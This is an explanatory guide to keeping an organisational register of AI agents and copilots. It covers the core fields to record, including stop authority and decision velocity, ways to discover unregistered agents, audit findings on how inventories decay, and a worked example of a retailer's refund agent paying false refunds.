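# Building an AI agent register: what to record, who can stop each agent, and how fast it acts

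## What an agent register is and what it has to answer

An agent register is an organisation's governed record of the AI agents and copilots it uses, with one entry for each. An agent is software driven by an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as sending, paying, changing or deleting, without a person carrying out each step. A copilot is an AI assistant that drafts or suggests while a person carries out the action. Each entry records the agent's name, the outside companies that supply it, everything it can reach, who put it into service, who is allowed to stop it, and how fast it acts.

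Companies keep agent registers partly because auditors and regulators increasingly expect them. A register has a harder use during an incident, when an agent is doing something wrong and an employee who may never have heard of it has to find out what it is and who can stop it. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts and found near-universal agreement that an inventory has to come before other controls. The sample is small, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but the conclusion holds without the interviews because nobody can restrict or halt an agent they don't know about.

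### From answering to acting

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If a customer tells a shop's chatbot about a broken kettle, it explains the returns policy, and the customer or a clerk does the rest. An agent usually runs on the same kind of model, a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. But developers also give an agent's model tools, which are connections to other systems. The model reads the customer's message along with its standing instructions, and instead of a reply it can write a request, such as a call to the payment system with an order number and an amount. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the task is complete.

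An imaginary online retailer uses an agent to pay refunds. The retailer bought the agent on one vendor's platform, and the agent runs on another company's model. The agent pays refunds averaging $40, normally 12 a minute and at most 120. The retailer will accept a loss of up to $10,000 from one fault, or 250 average refunds.

A chatbot's mistakes can cost money too. *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, guidance from the International Foundation for Information Technology (IF4IT) on keeping company records of agents, describes a case in which a tribunal held a company liable after its chatbot misstated company policy. The tribunal rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. But a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, whereas the refund agent does harm directly because it sends the money itself.

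Nobody has settled exactly what counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses two scales instead of a sharp line. One is action-space, the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. The other is autonomy, how freely the agent can choose its way to a goal, which depends partly on how closely people are involved. A person may approve every action, or only significant ones, such as any payment. A more autonomous agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount, and the most autonomous needs none, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

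A product can move along that scale when a user changes one setting. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a permissions menu in the code editor VS Code. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the default is "Manual permissions", under which Copilot asks for approval before any action that no rule or earlier approval covers. Under "Assisted permissions", a model judges which actions need a person's review. "Allow all" skips the ordinary confirmations, even for destructive actions, but does not override company policy or the limits of a sandbox, a restricted area that confines the files and network addresses a command can reach.

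Labels are a poor guide to which setting is in force because their meaning can change. When GitHub (2026) announced a preview of Autopilot in April, it was a permission level that let agents approve their own actions. According to the VS Code documentation, Autopilot in current Copilot sessions is a mode that keeps the agent working until it judges the task complete, and it leaves the permission level as the user set it. A note reading "Copilot, Autopilot on" therefore no longer shows that the agent can approve its own actions.

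In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an event trigger can turn a copilot into an agent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that a new file, a completed task or the passing of ten minutes can start an agent without a user prompt. The trigger can use only the credentials of the agent's maker, so the agent may keep acting with one employee's access long after that employee has stopped watching it. Makers can also limit an agent's autonomy. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends a setting that asks the user before a tool runs in sensitive domains. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a September roadmap item listed as "in development", describes a switch for individual tools that would hold an action, such as processing a payment, until a person approves it. Because a copilot can become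 an agent this easily, the register should include copilots too, and each entry should record the current autonomy setting.

### Why existing lists miss agents

Many companies already keep lists of their software and user accounts. Some, especially banks, also list their statistical models, such as those that score loan applications. Each of these lists contains some information about agents, but none shows them clearly.

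A software list has a line for each application, with its supplier and perhaps its cost. But an agent isn't necessarily an application. IF4IT points out that agents can sit inside applications or act on them from outside. The retailer's software list might well include the platform that runs the refund agent, but that line would look the same whether the platform ran no agents or forty.

User accounts come closer, since an agent needs some kind of login before it can do anything, but they still fall short. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) attributes this to engineers having designed identity systems for people, whom a company onboards, and services, which its engineers set up. A conventional service carries out the actions in its code, but an agent's model selects actions and composes their details as it runs, so a list of permissions shows what the agent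 could do but gives little idea of what it will attempt. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about credentials, which can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee its behaviour. It adds that operators can copy a model and run many instances at once, which makes it hard to tie an identity to one running agent.

An agent often has no account of its own. Elsayed and Jones report that company agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. A healthcare practitioner they interviewed described how, when a colleague with clearance for patient records builds an agent and shares it, people without clearance can reach the records through it. The account list shows only the colleague. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity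 from that of AI agents. The paper recommends keeping production agents off shared service accounts and never running them permanently under a person's identity.

A list of models can't serve as an agent register because it doesn't show how each model is used. The model behind the refund agent could also be used in a tool that summarises meetings, and its entry in the list would be identical. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online book, concludes that a registry's contents, such as an agent's owner, its tools and the data it can write to, are properties of the deployment, not the model.

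So a company can keep all of these lists in good order and still be unable to find out what an agent may do on its own, whom it acts for, or who can halt it. It is less clear whether this calls for a separate system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises companies to handle AI security within their existing frameworks. It also warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. A company can follow the advice and heed the warning by keeping the register in the same tool as its software list, provided each agent has its own entry with the right fields.

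### The register and the technical registry

Some software products have a feature with almost the same name. A technical registry is software that issues agents' identities or lets other systems look them up. One example is HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, part of the company's Vault product for managing passwords and keys. Each record enrols an agent, links it to a login identity, limits what it can be authorised to do, and gives an owner and a description. If an agent uses a login identity that has no such record, Vault treats it as an ordinary client and applies none of the rules for agents.

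A technical registry can be used to block an agent, but a written register cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or key that is missing from a "trusted registry". But a technical registry covers only the systems that connect to it. IF4IT rejects the idea that a registry inside one vendor's platform can serve as a company's official record. The refund agent's platform, for example, might list every agent that runs there but omit one in the retailer's email system. The register can draw on several technical registries, but it also needs facts that come from people, such as whom the company has authorised to stop an agent.

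Writers do not use these words consistently. Agent Axiom's *Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), a chapter of an online guide, uses "inventory" for every agent that exists and "registry" for those the company has classified and approved for real use. This registry is a governed record, so it is closer to a register than to HashiCorp's service. Agent Axiom's test for it is whether staff can find out who owns any agent in production and who must act when that agent drifts. Agent Axiom also warns that a registry nobody checks against the live systems becomes "neat but inaccurate".

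### The six core fields

Published lists of what to record are long. IF4IT sorts its suggested attributes into about two dozen groups. *The Integrator Advantage* has a "minimal" governance set of fourteen items, including a purpose statement and a risk classification. These details are worth recording, but someone dealing with a fault at night needs a shorter list first.

The agent field identifies the agent, which matters when several have similar names or run on the same platform. The vendor field covers any outside company that supplies the agent, its platform or its model, so the refund agent needs two names there. Access scope means everything the agent can read, change, spend or send, directly or through tools and other agents.

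In the register, the deployer is the person or team that put the agent into service and can explain how they set it up. In EU law, the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, and IMDA also uses the word for an organisation. In that sense the retailer is the deployer of every agent it runs, and writing its own name on every line of the register would help nobody.

Stop authority is a named person's standing right to halt an agent without asking anyone first. The business owner, who is answerable for the agent's purpose and results, may have neither the permission nor the means to stop it. IF4IT asks separately for an accountable owner and for someone with standing authority to stop the agent. *The Integrator Advantage* lists a business owner, a technical owner and a kill switch (a control that halts the agent), but doesn't assign the switch to anyone. The practitioners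 in Elsayed and Jones's study feared an agent that keeps giving itself tasks and has no clear human owner to hit the switch.

Decision velocity is the number of consequential actions an agent completes in a given time without a person approving each one. For the refund agent, this includes payments but not order lookups. Management writers use the term for how quickly an organisation makes decisions, which they usually want to increase. In a register, it measures one agent, and a high figure is a reason for caution. Agent Axiom's minimal record has no field for speed, a serious omission given the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

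An agent's speed helps determine whether a person can step in soon enough. Stop time runs from the first harmful action until the agent's actions stop taking effect. Time available runs from the first harmful action until the loss exceeds what the organisation will accept. If stop time is longer than time available, a named person will be too late even with full authority to stop the agent.

Suppose that on a Saturday evening the refund agent starts paying customers who have returned nothing. The employee on call opens the register and finds an entry that somebody created and never filled in:

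| Field | Question during the incident | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent is making these payments? | Blank |
| Vendor | Which outside companies supply it, and whom can the retailer call there? | Blank |
| Access scope | What else can it read, change, spend or send? | Blank |
| Deployer | Who put it into service and can explain how it should behave? | Blank |
| Stop authority | Who may halt it now, without asking anyone? | Blank |
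| Decision velocity | How many more refunds will it pay each minute? | Blank |

The retailer's contracts already identify the two vendors, and its payment records show how many refunds go out each minute. It is harder to find out on a Saturday evening who has the authority to stop an agent, because if nobody was ever given that authority, no document will record it.

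## Finding the agents and keeping the list complete

The refund agent had an entry in the register, although it was blank. If an agent is missing from the register, the employee on call has no entry to open. Companies need to search for missing agents, but first they have to decide what counts as one agent, because that choice can change the total by thousands.

### What gets its own entry

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents before it switched on a discovery tool from the security company CrowdStrike. The tool reported 18,000. They included programming assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and CrowdStrike would not say how many of the extra 17,700 were unauthorised. Part of the gap could come from how agents are counted. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026),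 Microsoft's security product Defender counts each combination of a user, a device and a type of agent as one agent. By that measure, 6,000 programmers who each use three assistants on one device would account for 18,000 agents, while a list of approved products might have only three entries.

There may be no natural unit for counting AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines an assistant that tries to speed up a home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on two other companies' models, and some of those agents are gone by the time investigators arrive. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They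 think the law will eventually need thick identity so that it can penalise agents directly. Thin identity is enough for a company's register, because during an incident the register only has to lead someone to a person who can stop the agent.

That purpose suggests that one entry should cover everything with the same answers in all six core fields, and that staff should split the entry as soon as its parts need different answers in any field. The refund agent's platform might run one copy on a quiet morning and twenty during a sale. If all the copies have the same access and the same person can stop them together, they share an entry, which records their total decision velocity. If the retailer used the same design to pay refunds from a second bank account under another manager, that agent would need its own entry.

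*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) supports keeping the agent separate from its running copies. An identity tied to one device or model instance depends on conditions that keep changing, and tracking every short-lived copy adds complexity. Investigators still need to know which copy did what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instance, its operator, who authorised it and how long its authority lasts, because short-lived agents can have lasting effects. Those details fit better in the logs than in the register, and each log line can include the agent's register entry number.

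| What the company finds | Where it goes | What the choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| A design in use in several places | One entry for each place where a core field differs | Staff must repeat any change to the design in several entries |
| A running copy | Under the entry for its deployment | Only the logs can show which copy made a bad payment |
| A sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of a task | Under the agent that started it, if it has no extra access and stops when that agent stops; otherwise its own entry | Somebody has to test whether it really does stop |
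| An agent inside purchased software | Its own entry once it can act on company data or systems | More entries, for agents that the vendor may change without notice |
| An employee's personal agent | One entry for each approved product in its standard set-up, with the number of users; a separate entry for any agent with extra access | An unusual set-up can hide in the group until somebody checks |

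Sub-agents are the hardest of these to get right. Arbel and his co-authors mention a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 of them, and separate entries for each would be out of date within minutes. A shared entry avoids that problem, but it is dangerous if it implies that one stop works for the whole group when it doesn't. In *AI Kill Switch Act*, an article for the agent-control company Waxell, Kelly points out that halting a parent agent achieves little if the agents it started keep running.

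The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, about when several AI uses can share one inventory entry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two such entries in the IRS inventory. One covered a model that helped researchers choose tax returns to audit, and that two other business units had since adopted to look for noncompliance. The other covered two independent programming tools, one for translating code and one for answering questions about it. IRS officials defended both entries because the uses in each shared a goal. GAO preferred separate entries, partly because a new setting can bring new risks. The six-field rule also requires separate entries in both cases, since different units have different people in charge and somebody could halt either programming tool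 while the other kept running.

### Where to look

The administration pages of agent platforms are the easiest place to start because they often show each agent's name, owner and creation date, but they can leave agents out. *Control 3.1*, part of an online governance guide for financial companies that use Microsoft's products, tells companies to check two Microsoft pages because each tracks different types of agent. One of the pages displays no more than 500 agents, takes about 15 minutes to refresh and can keep showing deleted agents for 48 hours. Microsoft has a preview feature that also brings in agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds, but it doesn't pick up a script that an employee runs on a laptop.

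An identity directory lists the accounts and keys that can log in to company systems. Most directories also show which outside applications employees have allowed to access their email or files, and those permissions are a good way to find agents in purchased software. The directory does not reveal an agent that uses a person's login. In a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, 53% said their organisations log agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). An account that is active at a steady pace all night is therefore worth checking, because an agent may be using it.

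Network logs show which computers contact AI services. Some companies also send their software's requests to AI models through a checkpoint called a model gateway, and its logs show which programs make those requests. Both could miss the refund agent because it runs on a vendor's platform, and the vendor's servers can contact the model company without using the retailer's network. Network monitoring also misses models that run entirely on a laptop, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

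Software on the laptop can close part of that gap. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that an ordinary software inventory misses agents without an installer and doesn't show whether anybody uses the installed ones. Newer tools look for agents as they run. In May, Microsoft (2026) said it would start by detecting only one local agent product, OpenClaw, on Windows devices. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that by November the list included ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop, but the method still couldn't find agents that weren't part of a known product, such as one an employee had written.

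Spending records can reveal subscriptions that don't appear on any administration page. But they miss free tools, and an agent that arrives as a new feature of an existing product may not change the bill. Contracts are also hard to search. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts often describe the result a supplier must deliver without mentioning AI. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought they were feasible, and GAO suggested that the procurement staff choose the search terms with the AI governance team. The IRS had yet to examine thousands of its contract documents.

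A company can ask its vendors directly by sending them a questionnaire. This would have helped the IRS, where officials responsible for a contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, said they had not known that the company used AI. Useful questions include whether the product can take actions, whose permissions it uses, and whether the vendor can switch on new agent features without the customer's consent. The answers go out of date with the next product update, and a company can only question the vendors it knows about.

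The remaining method is to ask the staff, who are often the only people who know what an agent is for and who looks after it. They tend to leave out anything they don't think of as an agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that creating an automated workflow can feel like assembling a shortcut. At the IRS, the officials responsible for missing entries knew about the AI governance process but didn't know that it applied to AI from contractors. It therefore helps to ask first what work now gets done without a person, and to use the word "agent" only later.

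Some employees won't declare their agents because they expect a ban. SAP quotes Max Goss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who warns that employees who can't do their work in approved tools will probably bypass the controls. Letting people declare agents without penalty for a limited period should uncover more agents.

### Estimating how many are still missing

Once a company has matched the agents from two of these sources, it can estimate how many appear in neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many in a later catch carry the mark.

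Suppose the identity directory turns up 60 agents, staff declare 45, and 30 appear in both. The combined list has 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 agents. Of the 45 declared agents, 30 are also in the directory, which is two thirds. If the declared agents are typical, the directory contains two thirds of all the company's agents, and 60 is two thirds of 90. As a formula:

estimated total = first source × second source / overlap = 60 × 45 / 30 = 90

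About 15 agents are therefore missing from both sources. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from the high seventies to about 100.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that being in one doesn't make an agent more likely to be in the other. This is rarely true in practice. A well-known agent with its own login will probably be in both the directory and the staff declarations, while an agent that runs on an employee's login and that the employee never mentions will be in neither.

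Suppose the company has 30 of these hidden agents on top of the 90. The true total is 120, but the 60, the 45 and the overlap of 30 in the formula don't change, so the estimate is still 90. If the sources were independent across all 120 agents, they would share only 60 × 45 / 120, or about 22. The actual overlap of 30 makes each source look more thorough than it is, and the estimate comes out too low because the formula divides by the overlap.

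Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. The directory may list an agent as "svc-finance-04" while staff call it "the invoice helper". If ten such pairs go unmatched, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 135. Sources that cover different kinds of agents cause a similar problem. A list of cloud agents and a list of laptop agents might not overlap at all, in which case the formula gives no answer.

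The two counts should date from the same week and use the same rule for what counts as one agent. The sources should have the same scope but miss agents for different reasons, so two administration pages from one vendor make a poor pair. When the matching is sound, it is safest to treat 90 as the minimum total, which means the 75 listed agents are at most about 83% of all agents.

### What the surveys measured

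Companies that sell agent-management software often say that 82% of organisations have found agents they didn't know about and that only 17% have visibility into their agents. Both figures come from real surveys, but neither measures how many agents a typical company doesn't know about.

Kelly's article for Waxell is among the articles that quote the 82% figure, which comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The Alliance, a non-profit security association, ran the survey online in January and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

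In the survey, 82% of respondents had discovered, within the past year, at least one agent or workflow that security or IT staff hadn't known about. The press release's headline says that enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the 82% includes companies that registered the agent the day they found it. It also excludes companies that never looked, so it partly measures how hard companies search. Still, it shows that such discoveries are common, and 41% of respondents had made more than one. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for building with language models (47%), which helps in deciding where to search. Since 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, at least half of the respondents must have been confident and also have found an unknown agent in the past year.

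The 17% comes from a different source, a survey by SAP LeanIX (2026), which sells software for mapping a company's IT. Hay (2026) quotes the figure and credits it correctly in *Building AI Agents got easier; managing them didn't*, on the blog of PubNub, which sells a network for managing agents. In March, SAP LeanIX surveyed 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers at organisations that are its own customers, 70% of them in Europe. The 17% is the share with visibility into how agents perform or whether they comply with rules, not the share that know which agents they have. The more relevant figure for a register is the 49% who had at least partial visibility into which agents were in use or which AI features their existing applications offered.

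Dataconomy reports that 17% of 235 senior security leaders surveyed govern at least half of their AI identities as strictly as they govern human users. Two other surveys are more relevant to a register. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry or inventory of agents and another 32% rely on records that are not real-time. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, Riley reports, 99% of respondents had found "ungoverned AI" in the past year, but only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. "Ungoverned AI" is a broader category than agents, and Palo Alto Networks sells security software.

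These surveys reach similar conclusions, which is some evidence even though most of the sponsors sell a remedy. But respondents described their own companies, and nobody compared their answers with what was actually running. Government auditors have made that kind of comparison.

### How lists decay

The IRS inventory, which covers all kinds of AI and not only agents, shows how a list falls behind. It grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but GAO found that 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 and did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Work on a tool for spotting insider threats started in November 2022, but the tool didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025. GAO also found at least one flaw in 62 entries, about half the list. Nearly 10% lacked the project's status or stage of development, so a reader couldn't tell whether the AI was running.

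Staff shortages caused some of this. After staff cuts in early 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews, which had involved meeting the people responsible for each use. Employees who worked on AI left at short notice, and their remaining colleagues could have a harder time telling whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. The governance team accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. That is sensible for a newly discovered agent, but a partial entry needs a deadline for completion, or it ends up like the refund agent's entry.

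Other federal agencies have had similar problems. GAO had earlier checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one, and that GAO found the agency had no policies or procedures for publishing one.

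The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems when the auditors asked. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Some of that gap reflects choices about what to publish, but it still shows that asking organisations directly can reveal many systems that a register lacks. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) counted 1,000 registered algorithms in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), but found that more than half of municipalities had registered none. It called for registration to become mandatory for government organisations.

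### Keeping entries true

The IRS already required staff to check each entry at least once a year and correct it whenever a change made it inaccurate. A rule like that relies on people remembering the register while they are busy with something else. Attaching the update to a step they can't skip works better. If an agent needs a new permission, the request form can have a field for its register number and send the change to the entry. The same can be done for a change of model or vendor, a higher rate limit, a looser approval setting, or a second department that wants to use the agent.

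Departures need the closest attention because an orphaned agent, one whose owner has left or moved on, will usually keep working. Nothing in the software depends on the owner being there. Microsoft's admin centre includes a task for managing agents without owners, and *Control 3.11*, from the same guide as *Control 3.1*, describes an automatic check that each owner still has an active account. This check catches people who have left the company but misses anyone who has moved to another department and kept the same account. The personnel department's process for leavers and transfers should therefore include searching every field of the register for the person's name, not just the owner field.

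*Control 3.11* sets deadlines according to how widely people use an agent. It allows 7 days to deal with an unregistered enterprise agent, 30 for a team's agent and 90 for a personal one. For a team's orphaned agent, one table gives 14 days and another gives 30. A more important weakness is that the deadlines depend on the type of agent, not on which person has left. The refund agent could run for two weeks without a business owner, but it should not run for even an evening without someone authorized to stop it. When that person leaves, the retailer should have a successor take over the same day or pause the agent until one does.

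These triggers will miss some changes, so owners should also confirm their entries from time to time. *Control 3.11* has companies check ownership weekly for enterprise agents, monthly for team agents and quarterly for personal ones. Owners can easily answer yes to "Is this still correct?" without checking, so it is better to ask them who can stop the agent and which systems it can change, then compare their answers with the entry. Stop drills, in which staff halt the agent, are a stricter check.

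Confirmation can only cover agents that are already in the register. *Control 3.11* sets a target of more than 95% completeness across mandatory fields, but a company could meet it with half its agents missing from the register. *Control 3.1* addresses this with a weekly comparison between the register and the platforms' lists. It also gives each agent a permanent number so that renaming an agent doesn't create a second entry or hide the first.

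Organisations also need a formal process for retiring agents, which only 21% of respondents in the Token Security survey had. Retiring an agent means removing its logins, keys and scheduled triggers, checking that nothing still runs, and only then marking its entry as retired. Removal can be slow, as Riley reports that 60% of organisations need manual work to revoke access for accounts that don't belong to people. The entry should stay in the register. If a customer disputes a refund eight months later, the retailer will need to know which agent paid it and who was in charge at the time.

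The strongest rule for keeping the list complete is to refuse credentials to unregistered agents. Whoever issues logins and keys asks for a register number first, which gives builders a reason to complete the entry. Microsoft enforced a version of this rule on its own platform. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through an old interface would stop working unless somebody registered them again before 15 June 2026.

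Automatic registration can defeat the purpose of the rule. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the software detected an engineer's agent and registered it with an identity service without anyone creating the record. This gets an agent onto a list quickly, but it can't appoint a person to stop it. An agent should therefore receive credentials only after a person has filled in the fields that need a human decision, above all the stop authority.

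The rule also doesn't cover an agent that uses an employee's own login, because such an agent never asks for credentials. As of April 2026, *Control 3.11* listed built-in blocking of unmanaged agents in Microsoft's business-app platform as a future feature and advised companies to rely on data-loss rules and security roles in the meantime. When a search finds an unregistered agent already doing useful work, cutting off its access at once may break a process that customers depend on. The company can instead give the agent a provisional entry, a named person who can stop it, and a date on which its access ends if the other fields are still blank.

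## Naming the agent, its vendor and its deployer

A provisional entry lets a useful agent keep running, but somebody still has to complete it. A name alone is not enough to identify the agent, its suppliers and the people involved with it, because two agents can share a name, and "owner" means an engineer in one product and a business manager in another.

### A number that never changes

Suppose someone copies the refund agent to test new instructions, and the copy keeps the name. On Saturday evening, the employee on call finds two agents named "Refund Agent" and pauses the test copy, so the original continues making payments.

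IF4IT's *Descriptive attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* gives each agent a display name and a permanent identifier that the company never reuses. It also has a field for aliases, because the team that works with an agent may know the "Returns Support Agent" only as "Returns Bot".

Identifying agents by display name can cause problems. HashiCorp's Vault requires each agent's display name to be unique only within one namespace, a separate section of the system, so two departments can each have a "refund-agent". Renaming an agent can also cause trouble for companies that manage Vault through Terraform, a tool that sets up systems from configuration files. According to Pulumi's *AgentRegistration* (2026), Terraform treats the display name as the agent's unique identifier, so changing the name deletes the record and creates another. The new record has a new creation time, so an agent that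 has run for months can look as if it started today.

One of IF4IT's example identifiers, "AGT-SUPPORT-TIER1-RETURNS", is easy to understand, but because the identifier is permanent, it will be wrong if the company moves that agent from customer support to finance. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes identifiers that end in 32 letters and digits. These never become misleading, but they are hard to read aloud. A short number such as AG-0147 avoids both problems, as long as the display name always appears next to it.

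The entry also needs the ID that each platform uses for the agent, because one agent can have several records even within one company's products. Microsoft, for example, keeps an agent's registry listing separate from its login identity. *Practice checkpoint 3 registering an agent with and without agent ID*, an exercise from the identity-security company Semperis, shows that Microsoft's registry accepts a listing with no login identity's ID. An employee who finds such a listing during an incident still has to work out which login to disable, perhaps from the name alone.

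### Purpose, version and status

"Pays refunds to customers who have returned goods" is a better statement of the refund agent's purpose than "Pays refunds", which would still describe the agent if it paid refunds in error. The fuller statement lets an employee who has never heard of the agent notice a problem. IF4IT suggests also describing how the agent differs from similar ones, which helps when two agents both handle returns.

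An agent and its model have separate versions. The agent's version changes when somebody edits its instructions, tools or guardrails (automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model). The model's version changes when its maker updates it or the platform switches to another model. IF4IT's *Technical attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* has separate fields for the model and its version. If the refund agent worked properly on Friday but not on Saturday, the engineer investigating will want to know which version changed.

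It also helps to record when the agent itself was last changed. Microsoft's documented registry record has a field for when someone last modified the agent on its original platform. Vault's "last updated" time refers only to the registry record, so it would stay the same if an engineer rewrote the agent's instructions.

IF4IT's *Lifecycle and Status attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* suggests six status values: proposed, active, under review, deprecated, retired and archived. None fits an agent that somebody halted an hour ago, so a register also needs "paused", with the time and the name of the person who paused it. Otherwise a colleague may assume that the agent has crashed and restart it.

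An agent's status in the register records what people have decided, which may differ from what the agent is doing. Microsoft's agent identities, the accounts agents use to log in, have a setting for whether the account is enabled. Comparing that setting with the register can reveal an agent marked "retired" that can still log in.

### The companies behind "vendor"

IF4IT's *Vendor and Supplier attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* replaces the single vendor field with a model provider, a platform provider and a builder. The builder may be the company itself, a vendor or a systems integrator (a firm that connects products to a customer's existing systems). It helps to record vendors and integrators separately, because a vendor that supplies an agent as a product usually keeps maintaining it, while an integrator may have finished the job and taken the best knowledge of how the agent works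 with it. The four layers are then agent supplier, platform, model provider and integrator, and one company may fill several of them.

Separate fields also let a company search by layer. IF4IT's *Understand the relationship between the AI Agents Inventory and the Vendors Inventory* gives the example of counting how many agents depend on one model provider, which a single vendor field can't show. If that provider withdraws a model, the company can list the affected agents at once.

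A buyer may not know which model an agent uses. Virginia ODGA's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form from the state's data governance office, asks for the name, provider and version of every model or outside AI component in a product. If the vendor hasn't disclosed these details, the form tells staff to request them. Buyers should ask before signing the contract, when the vendor has the most reason to answer.

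Names alone don't help much during a fault, and IF4IT's vendor group adds only a support status, such as "supported" or "end-of-life". For each layer, the register should also record what the company can change without the customer's agreement, what it can switch off, and whom to contact in an emergency.

Platform vendors can change who can create agents. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reported in October that Microsoft would soon add a setting to control whether users can create blueprints, the templates for agents' login identities. The setting would be on by default, so users could create blueprints unless the customer turned it off. Microsoft announces such changes to administrators, but the news may never reach the person who looks after a particular agent.

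Vendors can also stop agents. Microsoft's documentation for agent identities includes a field that shows whether Microsoft has disabled an agent's blueprint, for example because of suspicious activity or a breach of its services agreement. Microsoft's *Agent blueprint* explains that the credentials an agent identity uses are set up on its blueprint, so disabling one blueprint could halt every agent that depends on it. An employee at a retailer using these agents who doesn't know this might spend an hour looking for a fault in the retailer's own systems.

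The platform field should name where the agent runs, even if staff normally see it somewhere else. Administrators can bring another company's agents into Microsoft's registry, but they can take only the actions that the other platform's interface supports. An agent may therefore appear on a Microsoft screen that has no working control for it.

The emergency contact should be one that answers on a Saturday evening, which rules out most account managers. It should come with the customer number and any other details the vendor will ask for before it acts. For the refund agent, the vendor field might look like this:

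| Layer | Company | Can change without the retailer's agreement | Can switch off | Emergency contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent supplier | Platform vendor | Built-in instructions and features | The refund agent | 24-hour incident line, with the retailer's customer number |
| Platform | Platform vendor | Default settings and connections to other systems | Every agent in the retailer's account | Same line |
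| Model provider | Model company | The model's behaviour and retirement date | Access to the model | None direct; the platform vendor makes the call |
| Integrator | None; the retailer's staff set it up | – | – | – |

The table shows that the retailer depends on the model company but can't call it, so it has to report any problem with the model through the platform vendor's incident line.

### Four people behind one field

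Suppose the refund agent's entry had only one field for people, "Owner", and it named the head of customer service. When the false refunds begin, the employee on call rings her. She is responsible for the agent's results and can confirm that the payments are wrong, but she has never seen its settings. She suggests the analyst who put it into service. He remembers the set-up, but he has moved to another team and no longer has a login, so he suggests the engineer who maintains the agent now. The engineer can open the controls but believes that only the head of customer service may suspend refunds.

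If each call takes seven minutes and every refund is false, an agent working at its normal rate will have paid out $10,080 by the end of the third call (21 minutes × 12 refunds a minute × $40). That is more than the retailer will accept, even though everyone answered the phone and tried to help.

Any of the three could reasonably have been listed under "Owner". The head of customer service is the business owner, the analyst is the deployer, and the engineer is the technical maintainer, who keeps the agent working and can change its settings. A fourth role, the user, is usually a group, in this case the customer service staff who send cases to the refund agent. They may be the first to notice a fault, and they need to know when somebody pauses the agent because they will have to handle the refunds themselves.

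In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. The register should still have a separate field for each role, with the name repeated, so that staff can see which fields to change when the company later divides the work. None of the four roles includes the right to stop the agent unless the company grants it.

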